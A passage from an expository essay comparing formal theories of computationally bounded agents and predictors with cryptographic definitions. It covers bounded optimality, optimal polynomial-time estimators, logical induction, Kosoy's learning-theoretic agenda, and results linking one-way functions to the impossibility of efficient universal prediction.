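Critics answer that none of this applies to real systems. One compares the study of idealized agents to string theory, which tries to understand particles by reasoning about energies nobody can reach, and says the field has persistently failed to make testable predictions about present or near-future machines. Supporters reply that much of the field doesn't reason about ideal superintelligences, and they point to early signs that language models predict the output of short random programs fairly well without further training. But such experiments bear on Solomonoff induction, which has no actions, so they would support AIXI as a model of prediction but would not help settle the dispute over embedded agents.

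Both sides are partly right because "embedded" has more than one meaning. An agent can now share a world with equals and model itself in it, which refutes the claim that the AIXI tradition could never represent such a situation. But a real agent is also much smaller than its world, while every agent in these theories considers all computable worlds. Wyeth and Hutter mention a far more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a string of bits on the environment's tape. They write that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

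Shannon's definition idealizes the physical situation too. His attacker sees the ciphertext and nothing else, although a cipher machine might hum differently for different key bits and so give away a message under a perfect one-time pad. The repair takes one line. Let $H$ be the hum, add it to what the attacker sees, and require

$$P(M=m \mid C=c,\, H=h) = P(M=m).$$

The definition of perfect secrecy does not change when a noisy machine fails to meet it. Similarly, Shannon could ignore limits on the attacker's computing power because the attacker's computer was not part of his definition. AIXI removes the computing limits on the agent itself. Such an agent cannot exist in a computable world, so Hutter had to place it outside. Reflective oracles allow the agent to be part of its world, but only by giving everything else there access to the same uncomputable oracle.

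## The case for defining the bounded agent directly

Other researchers include the limit on computing in the definition, as Goldwasser and Micali did for the attacker, instead of adding an oracle to the world. They then ask which predictor or agent is best within that limit.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) objects that artificial intelligence had based its theory on perfect rationality, which no machine can achieve. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived. Working out which action that is takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. Many AI researchers had settled for programs that eventually return whatever action was best when the program began computing. A chess program of this sort finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times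 too long. Others wanted the agent to choose its calculations as carefully as its actions, but choosing the best calculation is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original.

Their answer is to optimise over programs, because designers choose programs and not individual actions. A program is bounded-optimal if

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

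where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected score of program $l$ on that machine, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with stated probabilities.

A chess computer with 8 megabytes ($2^{26}$ bits) of program memory can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. The bounded agent can be defined as such a program. A program that searches the whole game would not qualify, because it would lose on time. Some program always satisfies this definition, since a finite set of programs has a best member, whereas no program satisfies the definition of AIXI.

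Nobody knows which chess program is best for a given machine, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a much smaller problem. Their example is a mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. The agent has a few decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. It runs some of them in a fixed order, and when time is up it acts on the best answer it has finished. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows it has 10 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected quality of 0.25, and so does running the 2-second procedure followed by the 5-second one. The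 best program therefore depends on the environment as well as the machine.

The agent can learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most the learning error in the procedures plus twice the error in the quality estimates.

### Allowing a faster machine

Strict optimality is fragile, because replacing one instruction with a slightly quicker one can change which program is best. Complexity theorists avoid this by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the program's worst score over environments of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine running $k$ times as fast. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

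$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. In other words, a faster computer is all the program needs to match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments. They speed up the machine, and don't simply give the program more time, because these programs decide for themselves how long to think.

Under the looser definition, an agent can handle an unknown deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. Suppose the interruption comes after $t$ seconds. The shortest deadline on the list that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and the programs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ seconds in total. A machine four times as fast finishes them by time $t$, so the answer is at least as good as the one from a program built for a deadline of exactly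 $t$ on the original machine.

With the three procedures above, the agent runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second procedure for each of the next two deadlines, and then the 7-second procedure. On the faster machine it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely at any moment within 10 seconds, its expected score is 0.55, against 0.25 for the best program on the slower machine. Most of that gain comes from the hardware. A program designed for the faster machine and this deadline distribution would score 0.58, so not knowing the distribution lowers the score only slightly here.

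The theory requires the designer to supply the environments, their probabilities and the score, whereas Solomonoff's prior was meant to remove the need to choose probabilities. Defining the best program as a maximum over programs also doesn't show how that program works. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department picks its doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Not knowing how the program works is a handicap for alignment, since we can't predict what it will do outside $\mathbf{E}$ just from knowing that it scores best in $\mathbf{E}$.

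Limits can also let agents do things that unlimited agents can't. When two unlimited agents play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, they defect in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's memory has fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. Public-key encryption also depends on limits, in this case on the eavesdropper's computing power.

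### A probability for a question with a fixed answer

Russell and Subramanian's agent is uncertain about which environment it is in. A limited machine is also uncertain about things it could work out in principle. Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) introduces this second kind of uncertainty with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. Roughly one in sixteen numbers of that size is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over 20%. At those odds, the bet is worth taking. Classical Bayesian theory doesn't allow a probability of 20% here, because the digits already determine whether the number is prime. The probability must be 0 or 1, and in this case it is 0, since the number is 271 × 28,099.

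Earlier writers had mostly attached probabilities to sentences of formal logic. Kosoy points out that anyone can settle a bet on 7614829 in a known amount of time, whereas nobody knows how long a bet on the existence of an odd perfect number would stay open. She considers instead a source that produces random questions of size $k$, each with a yes-or-no answer. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An efficient program $P$ gives a probability $P(x)$ for yes. It is an optimal estimator if, for every efficient rival $Q$, there is a negligible function $\varepsilon$ with

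$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-a(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-a(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k).$$

Squared error suits the purpose because it rewards honest probabilities. If the answer is yes to 30% of a set of questions and nothing distinguishes those questions from the rest, answering 0.3 every time gives an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for answering 0 and 0.25 for answering 0.5.

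In the same notation, two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ have indistinguishable encryptions if, for every efficient attacker $A$, there is a negligible $\varepsilon$ with

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{Enc}(m_0))=1] - \Pr[A(\text{Enc}(m_1))=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(k).$$

Both conditions cover every efficient program, including those nobody has written yet, and tolerate the same kind of error, but they define success differently. The cryptographer wants the attacker to do no better than a coin toss, which is a fixed standard. An optimal estimator only has to match the best efficient alternative, however good or bad that is.

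If the questions come from a cipher, the two conditions are closely related. Let the question be a ciphertext $x$ and the answer the encrypted bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of exactly 1/4. Suppose some efficient $Q$ has an average error of $1/4-\delta$. Then an attacker can run $Q$ on the ciphertext and guess 1 with probability $Q(x)$. Let $Q(x) = 1/2 + d$, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the bit is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0. The guess is right with probability $1/2 + ds$, and the squared error is $1/4 - ds + d^2$. For the error to average $1/4-\delta$, the average of $ds$ must be at least $\delta$, so the attacker guesses correctly with probability at least $1/2+\delta$. If the cipher is secure, $\delta$ must be negligible, so no efficient $Q$ does more than negligibly better than always answering 1/2.

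Kosoy proves a result of this kind from the existence of one-way functions. The result also makes precise Goldwasser and Micali's loose remark about a limited attacker's probabilities, since interception does not change the optimal estimate.

Optimal estimators behave a lot like ordinary probabilities. Suppose an estimator assigns 0.7 to a tenth of all questions, and the answer is yes for only half of those. Changing these estimates to 0.5 and leaving the rest alone would lower the average squared error by $0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.004$. That isn't negligible, so the estimator wasn't optimal. Optimal estimators are therefore well calibrated, at least on groups of questions that aren't too rare. Kosoy also proves that estimates for mutually exclusive events add up, that two natural ways of computing conditional probabilities give the same result, and that in suitable cases the estimates for independent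 events multiply.

Showing that a given program is optimal is harder, because it requires proving that no efficient program does better. Kosoy avoids this problem with a more permissive error term. If programs get a short hint that depends only on the size of the question, an optimal estimator exists for every problem. The proof is almost trivial, since the hint can be the best short program for that size.

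A more informative theorem covers problems where one can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on a large sample of these questions, picks the one with the smallest squared error and runs it on the new question. With programs of up to 20 bits, Kosoy's recipe uses $20^4 = 160{,}000$ sample questions, so about two million programs each have to run 160,000 times. The length limit grows slowly with the size of the problem, which keeps the work polynomial. The limit eventually becomes high enough to include any particular rival, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens at a practical problem size.

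### Prices no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues connected with MIRI, deals with formal sentences, which Kosoy set aside. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 23 cents amounts to a probability of 23%. Every day a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, and the market sets new prices. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares each day. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

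Under this condition, if an efficient program prints one theorem after another, each with an enormously long proof, the theorems' prices must approach a dollar, often long before anyone has a proof. If the prices stayed well below a dollar, a trader could keep buying the theorems and collect when the proofs arrived. If no efficient method predicts far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near ten cents. A statement that its own price today is below 50 cents ends up trading at about 50 cents, which is similar to the random answers of a reflective oracle.

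Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices, so a computer could run it in principle, unlike Solomonoff induction. It is far too slow to use, and some of that slowness is unavoidable. If an efficient program could compute the prices, a trader could run the same program. If the market then priced a new statement each day that its own price is below 50 cents, the trader would know in advance whether the statement was going to be true, and could buy or sell accordingly and make at least 50 cents every time. The market must therefore do more computing than any trader it resists. With a cipher, by contrast, the sender of the million-bit message does a modest amount of work, and the attacker can do $2^{80}$ steps without making progress.

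### What the learning-theoretic agenda asks of an agent

Kosoy's larger research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is about agents, which, unlike estimates and prices, act on the world. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She aims to turn this description into a formal definition, starting from AIXI and the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning, which studies learning from rewards. She wants the definition to include humans, partly because a machine meant to learn someone's values needs a theory of what it is learning them from.

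*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the programme, compares its goal to provable security in cryptography. If one could prove that a design is aligned within a mathematical model, the remaining worry would be whether the model's assumptions hold, just as a provably secure protocol can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy also argues that every basic question about agency matters for alignment. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AIs. If it has an aspect that nobody understands, it is probably misaligned. The second claim is easier to doubt, since engineers often get things to work before they understand them. Kosoy's reason is that alignment is a small target, and an effect nobody accounted for would probably make a design miss it.

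The agenda requires more than AIXI's optimality, which is an average over all computable worlds, because we live in only one. Learning theorists usually ask for a bound on regret that holds in every environment of some class. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the start. No agent can have such a bound for all computable environments. Suppose one door leads to a reward forever and another to nothing forever, and in a second possible world the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent picks, it is stuck with nothing in one of the two worlds.

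An agent can be slow to learn even when none of its mistakes are irreversible. Suppose it gets a reward only after typing a 20-bit password, and learns whether the password was right only at the end. The environment has a short description, and the agent can always start again, but it needs about half a million attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes. The same large number of possibilities that makes a key secure therefore rules out any general bound on regret that grows only modestly with the length of the description and the time needed to get from one state to another.

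For environments with few states and no irreversible steps, polynomial-time methods come close to optimal behaviour in the long run. But these environments are too simple to describe the real world, and the priors over them usually don't favour simple hypotheses. If the agent can also make irreversible mistakes, such as falling off a cliff, approximating the best policy is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

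AIXI also has the wrong kind of goal for Kosoy's purposes, because its rewards are part of what it observes. People care about how many strangers have malaria, although they never observe the number. She argues that replacing an unobserved quantity with its expected value given the observations doesn't solve the problem, because a guarantee about the average then needn't hold in the actual universe.

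### When the true world is not on the list

The grain-of-truth problem is one case of a wider difficulty. A real agent can only consider hypotheses it has the computing resources to run, so the true world is usually not among them, whether or not that world contains other agents. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable case. They have a well-developed theory of it for plain prediction, but they know much less about it for agents, whose actions change what they see next, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

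Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 60% and 80% on each toss, and not what determines the exact figure. Betting on heads then wins at least 60% of the time. If the hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, the agent should in the long run win nearly that often, even if an opponent far more complicated than the agent picks the probability before each toss. But if a winning bet pays 1 and not betting pays a sure 0.65, the agent won't bet, even though the coin might really land heads 80% of the time. It could correct this only if it had a sharper hypothesis.

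In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for hypotheses of this kind, with an adversary free to choose any distribution from the set at each step, but they don't address computational efficiency. So the agenda has efficient methods for simple worlds and guarantees for much richer ones, but no efficient methods with guarantees for the richer worlds. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this gap among the questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. The institute asks for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and under which an agent can plan optimally, and researchers can compute its regret, in time polynomial in the length of the description.

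Kosoy has also outlined a protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, by which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them, but she describes it as a hypothesis. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that it would do so in time, and most of the work remained to be done. She told Petillo that she expected multiple decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk. MIRI, which had supported her work, turned mainly to policy because it expected that risk much sooner.

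### The proposals against the six requirements

The six requirements for a cryptographic definition carry over to agents fairly easily if the "attacker" is whatever the guarantee has to withstand, such as a rival program or the environment.

| Requirement | Bounded optimality | Optimal estimators | Logical induction | Learning-theoretic agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected property | The highest expected score the machine allows | Squared error as low as any efficient rival's | Nobody profits without limit at limited risk | Nearly the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees |
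| Attacker's access | None; the designer states the environments and their probabilities | The same questions, from a known source | All prices and proved theorems | The environment picks any behaviour the hypothesis allows |
| Compute bound | One particular machine | Polynomial time for estimator and rivals | Polynomial time for traders, none for the market | Polynomial time is the aim; the richest results have no bound |
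| Tolerated failure | Zero, or a machine $k$ times faster | A negligible or similar error | Any fixed sum of money | Regret that becomes small per step |
| Hardness assumption | None | One-way functions, in the simplest examples | None | None so far |
| Reduction | None | A better estimator becomes a guesser of the hidden bit | None from a hard problem | None so far |

Optimal estimators come closest to Goldwasser and Micali's definition, and they are the only proposal here with a reduction from a standard hardness assumption. But they define a predictor, not an agent, and the last two rows of the table are empty for the two proposals that do define an agent.

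A bigger gap is the lack of a protected property. All four proposals define good performance on a task someone has already chosen. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the score is part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. If the score is badly chosen, a bounded-optimal program will be very effective at achieving the wrong outcome. Kosoy's protocol is meant to supply the missing property, but nobody has proved that it does.

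### Is the problem as hard as complexity theory?

In 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on computational complexity, posted *Call for suggestions* on LessWrong, asking for ideas for the AI safety course later described in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Cole Wyeth, the doctoral student who doubts that there will be a clean theory of bounded agents, wondered in a comment whether understanding computational uncertainty might be as hard as much of complexity theory, perhaps literally, in the sense that it contains complete problems for well-studied complexity classes. In that case, it could be far too ambitious to expect a solution before machines match people at most intellectual work. By November 2025 Wyeth was calling the problem intractable in full generality.

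Wyeth also thinks the problem matters less than it once did. MIRI's work on trusting a successor assumed an AI that rewrites its own readable source code. Today's systems consist of trillions of numbers that nobody can read, and an AI doing engineering would more likely train a new system than edit itself. We can run such a system on any input, but we don't know which inputs it will meet. He compares this to a neuroscientist who has complete readings of a brain but can't process them all in time, so she might as well have a coarser sensor.

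The comparison holds as long as nobody has more computing power than the observer. Nobody can predict the brain from coarse readings, but if the readings are complete and the observer can't process them all, someone with more computing power can still predict it. Ciphers depend on this difference, and so does alignment when the supervised machine can calculate more than its supervisors.

Some questions about computational uncertainty can be answered without solving complexity theory's big open problems. Barak remarked in the same thread that how a weak agent can check a strong one is close to his own field, where researchers have studied such checks for decades. For example, multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check someone else's answer, we can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by the original tables and by the claimed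 product, and compare the results. This takes three million multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. This guarantee needs no unproved assumption, and where cryptographers did need one, they stated it and continued their work.

Cryptography has an advantage that a theory of agents lacks, because a cryptographer needs only one kind of hard problem and can choose it. An agent has to deal with whatever questions arise, and needs to recognise the easy ones as well as the hard ones. One-way functions, if they exist, guarantee that some sequences look random to every efficient predictor. For a theory of bounded agents, we also need to know whether a single efficient method could find the pattern in all the other sequences.

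## Whether efficient universal prediction is possible

Cryptographers use the term universal extrapolation for an efficient method that can continue any sequence from any efficient process. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin, who had earlier made Solomonoff's formula rigorous, proved that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Standard private-key cryptography needs one-way functions to make short keys safe, and if they exist, no efficient predictor can be as general as Solomonoff's.

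### Running a process backwards

Let $M$ be a polynomial-time program that takes its randomness from a tape of coin tosses, and suppose we see only the beginning of its output. Extrapolating $M$ means producing a random continuation with nearly the probabilities $M$ would give after that beginning. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call universal extrapolation possible if efficient algorithms can do this for every polynomial-time program. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, describe the same ability as sampling in reverse. Given the beginning of an output, the algorithm picks at random one of the tapes that lead to it, and can then rerun $M$ on that tape and copy out the rest.

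Suppose $M$ tosses three coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its first output bit is 1 if $a$ or $b$ is heads, and its second is 1 if $a$ and $c$ are both heads. Six of the eight possible tapes give a first bit of 1, and two of those six also give a second bit of 1. So after we see a first bit of 1, the second bit is 1 with probability 1/3. An algorithm that picks one of the six tapes at random and reruns $M$ on it gets a second bit of 1 a third of the time. An algorithm that always returns the tape with three heads also finds a valid tape, but it would predict a second 1 with certainty.

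It isn't obvious that inverting functions is enough for extrapolation. A one-way function is secure if nobody can find any input that produces a given output, while extrapolation requires a random input that produces it. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if efficient algorithms can find some such input for every efficient function, they can also find one that is nearly uniformly random. One half of the 1990 theorem follows. The function that turns a tape into the first $k$ bits of $M$'s output is easy to compute, so if no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can invert this one and extrapolate $M$.

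For the other half, suppose one-way functions exist. Then pseudorandom generators exist too, and one of them can serve as $M$, with its seed as the tape. Once enough of the output is known, only one seed fits it, so only one continuation is possible and an extrapolator would have to print it. Anyone could then test a string by extrapolating its first half and comparing the result with the second half. The generator's output would pass and a string of coin tosses would almost certainly fail, so the generator would not be secure.

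### Predicting and measuring simplicity

Solomonoff's method predicts by favouring short programs. Liu and Pass show that when programs have a time limit, even finding the length of the shortest one is as hard as breaking a cipher. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ may depend on the length of $x$. Unlike $K$, it can be computed by running every program for $t$ steps, but there are too many programs for this to be practical.

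Liu and Pass call $K^t$ mildly hard on average if, for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of strings of length $n$, once $n$ is large enough. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average, for any polynomial time limit at least slightly longer than the string. Earlier candidates for one-way functions came from particular problems such as factoring, which a large quantum computer could solve. Liu and Pass present computing $K^t$ as the first natural problem whose average difficulty determines whether one-way functions exist.

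A guess of 1,000 bits for the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a random 1,000-bit string is within about ten bits of the truth more than 99.9% of the time. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than this fixed guess could break one-way functions.

One direction of their proof uses an inverter to compute $K^t$. The function to be inverted takes a number $\ell$ and a string, runs the first $\ell$ bits of the string as a program for $t$ steps, and returns $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. We run the inverter on $(1, z)$, then $(2, z)$, and so on, and $K^t(z)$ is the first $\ell$ for which it finds a valid input.

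The inverter works on typical outputs of the function, which aren't the same as typical strings $z$. But every $n$-bit string has a program only slightly longer than the string, so the function produces each string with at least roughly $1/n$ times its probability under coin tosses. If the inverter fails rarely enough on the function's outputs, it therefore also fails rarely on random strings.

The other direction starts from the million-bit pad. If the program for its generator has 1,000 bits, the output $G(s)$ has a fast program of about 1,128 bits, counting the seed, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits. Anyone who could compute $K^t$ for every string could therefore tell the two apart. But an algorithm that works only for most strings might fail on the generator's outputs, because there are only $2^{128}$ of them among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$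 strings. Liu and Pass avoided this problem by building a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. A generator that stretches 990 bits to 1,000 can produce almost one in a thousand of the 1,000-bit strings, so an algorithm that fails rarely enough must get most of them right.

Together, the two theorems imply that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when $K^t$ is mildly hard on average, a corollary that Liu and Pass draw. The proof uses one-way functions as an intermediate step. They also mention a more direct intuition, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, that a simple beginning should have many likely continuations and a complicated one should have few.

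### The pad as a sequence to predict

Suppose a predictor receives the million bits of $G(s)$ one at a time. The program for $G$ and the seed total 1,128 bits, and Solomonoff induction's summed squared error is at most $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}$ times that length, or about 390 over the whole stream. A predictor with unlimited computing power that already knew the program for $G$ would do better. The first 128 or so bits would look like coin tosses, with a squared error of about 1/4 each and 32 in total, and by then almost no seed except the right one would fit the bits received.

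An efficient predictor stays near the cost of pure guessing, which is 250,000. Suppose its average squared error, over random seeds, were $1/4 - \delta$ per bit. As with the optimal estimators, guesses drawn from its probabilities would be right with probability at least $1/2 + \delta$. To test a string, one could then pick a random position, give the predictor everything before it, and answer "pseudorandom" if the guess for the next bit is right. On coin tosses this happens exactly half the time, so the test has a gap of at least $\delta$. If no test within $2^{80}$ steps has a gap above $2^{-40}$, every predictor within about that limit has a total error of at least

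$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac14 - 2^{-40}\right) \approx 249{,}999.999999.$$

This comparison follows from Solomonoff's bound and the generator's security, though Impagliazzo and Levin did not state it in this form. It means that if the generator used in the bounded successor to perfect secrecy exists, universal prediction has no bounded successor that approaches the true probabilities as Solomonoff induction does. Nobody has proved that such a generator exists, and the secrecy proof also depends on this assumption. But anyone who found an efficient universal extrapolator could also break every private-key cipher with short keys.

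This difficulty does not depend on the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction. A predictor that mixes predictions as Solomonoff did, but uses only programs of up to 1,128 bits and runs each for at most a billion steps, is computable and stays within the budget of 390 errors. However, it has to run around $2^{1{,}129}$ programs. Every program it needs is short and fast, and the time goes into finding the right one, as it does for an attacker who tries every key.

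The limit also applies to agents, since an environment could give an agent one point for each bit of the stream it guesses correctly. An agent that knew $G$'s program and had unlimited time would miss about 64 of the million points. Every efficient agent would collect about 500,000 on average.

The theorem does not affect the log-loss guarantee, though, which compares Solomonoff's mixture only with the predictors on its list. Efficient programs can have this guarantee too. A mixture of the two million or so predictors with up to 20 bits, each with a limit on its steps, is an ordinary program whose log loss is at most about 20 bits more than that of the best of them. On the pad's stream, they all have a log loss of about a million bits, so the mixture is nearly as good as any of them but useless. The same is true of Kosoy's optimal estimators on such a stream. A bounded successor guaranteed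 to match every efficient rival therefore remains possible, but its predictions may still be poor.

### Weaker goals and the same obstacle

A less ambitious form of learning might be possible even if efficient universal prediction is not. Goldberg and colleagues compare five goals, which they call "learning paradises". The strongest is universal extrapolation with a single efficient algorithm for all short programs. Next is learning to imitate a source from independent samples, followed by two forms of learning to label examples. The weakest is labeling a new example slightly better than chance, on average over randomly chosen rules and examples. An efficient method for any of these goals gives one for every weaker goal.

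If secure cryptography exists, no efficient learner can predict every efficiently computable pattern even slightly better than chance. From a one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign a bit to every input in a way that no efficient observer can tell from coin tosses. Suppose an efficient learner could see the bits for some inputs and then guess the bit for a new one correctly 51% of the time. It would be right only 50% of the time on real coin tosses, so an observer could use its success rate to tell the two apart, and the function would not be pseudorandom.

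This result covers every rule that a small circuit can compute, including the rules of a cipher. Goldberg and colleagues note that it doesn't conflict with the practical success of machine learning. The algorithms in use aren't guaranteed to work for all small circuits, and they aren't known to break standard ciphers.

Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem concerns each process separately, so different processes may need different extrapolators. A weaker kind of hardness than secure ciphers require is enough to rule out a single extrapolator for all short programs. In this kind, each function comes with a public string, and every efficient inverter fails on infinitely many of these strings, which may differ from one inverter to another. Ciphers need more because the designer has to choose a system that no attacker can break. A world without secure ciphers might therefore still lack a single efficient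 predictor for all short programs.

### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

Goldberg and colleagues also define what an efficient version of Solomonoff's method would have to do. An unknown random program of at most $s$ bits runs for at most $t$ steps and prints a sequence of $m$ symbols, each $n$ bits long. The predictor has to produce the next symbol with nearly the right probabilities, so that no event's probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$. It has to do this at a fraction of at least $1-\delta$ of the positions, on average over the sequences.

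The theorem assumes there is an efficient algorithm that estimates how compressible a string is. Given $x$ and $t$, its estimate must be at least $K(x)$ and at most $K^t(x)$ plus a small multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. The estimate would have to be little more than 1,128 for the pad's stream and close to a million for a million coin tosses, so one call to the algorithm would break the pad. Such an algorithm can't exist even under the weaker hardness assumption that rules out a single extrapolator. If secure ciphers exist, the theorem doesn't apply, but its proof shows where Solomonoff's argument fails under a time limit and what would repair it.

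The natural first step is to replace Solomonoff's prior with a fast version. Let $Q_t(y)$ be the probability that a universal machine prints $y$ within $t$ steps when one feeds it coin tosses, and let $q^t(y) = -\log_2 Q_t(y)$. This prior gives any fast source of $s$ bits at least a $2^{-O(s)}$ share of the probability, so the log-loss bound still holds, up to constants. But someone has to sample the next symbol of a string that begins with the part already seen, and the known method takes time exponential in that part's computational depth,

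$$\mathrm{cd}^t(y) = q^t(y) - K(y).$$

Depth is the number of bits that a time limit adds to the best description. A million zeros and a million coin tosses both have almost no depth, because a time limit barely changes how many bits it takes to describe them. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits but takes $10^{30}$ steps, and fast programs can do no better than the equivalent of 50,000 bits. That string has a depth of 49,000 bits. The stream from the pad is shallow, because its short program is also fast. It is unpredictable because the seed is hard to find, a difficulty that the theorem's assumption removes.

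A source of $s$ bits can produce strings with depth proportional to $s$, so for a source of 1,000 bits, exponential time would mean something like $2^{1{,}000}$ steps. To avoid this, the predictor divides the sequence into long blocks. Partway through a block, it gives all the earlier blocks to the universal machine as advice, an extra input that doesn't count toward program length. Only the part of the current block already seen serves as context, the beginning that the sampled string has to match.

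A rough calculation, with all constant factors set to one, shows the gain. Suppose a fast source of 1,000 bits runs for $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, and its output is split into 50 blocks. Under the assumption, such a source rarely produces a sequence deeper than about 1,000. The depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus $\log_2 t = 20$ bits per block. The average block therefore has a depth of at most about $1{,}000/50 + 20 = 40$, which corresponds to $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion.

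Using the whole past as advice would mean restarting the predictor with new advice at every bit. The time limit adds about 20 bits of log loss at each restart, so the loss would be 20 bits for each bit predicted, which is worse than guessing. If the predictor restarts only once in each of 50 blocks, the total loss is $1{,}000 + 50 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ bits, however long the blocks are. Over a sequence of two million bits, this is 0.001 per bit, enough for the probabilities to be within 0.1 of the truth at 90% of positions. By the same rough accounting, Solomonoff's own predictor needs a sequence of a million bits to reach this accuracy.

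The running time is less encouraging. An average depth of 40 doesn't suffice if the predictor must succeed at 90% of positions, since a tenth of the blocks might be up to ten times deeper. Allowing for those takes $2^{400}$ steps. This simple version is polynomial in $t$ for any fixed $\delta$, but the exponent grows as $\delta$ shrinks. A more complicated proof gives a running time that is polynomial in $1/\delta$ as well, at the price of a much longer sequence. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

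$$m \ge n^2 \cdot s \cdot \varepsilon^{-6} \cdot \delta^{-5},$$

which for single bits and the same example is $10^{14}$. Goldberg and colleagues list it as an open problem whether about $s\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,\delta^{-1}$ symbols, a million in this example, would be enough.

### Predicting answers instead of the sequence

Another way to weaken the task doesn't require assuming that ciphers are breakable. In *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), items arrive one at a time, and the learner answers a yes-or-no question about each, then finds out the right answer. For example, the items might be daily weather maps and the question whether a river will flood. The learner doesn't have to predict the items themselves, and each may depend on all the earlier ones in any way. The right answer depends only on the current item, through a rule that is fixed in advance and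 belongs to a known class.

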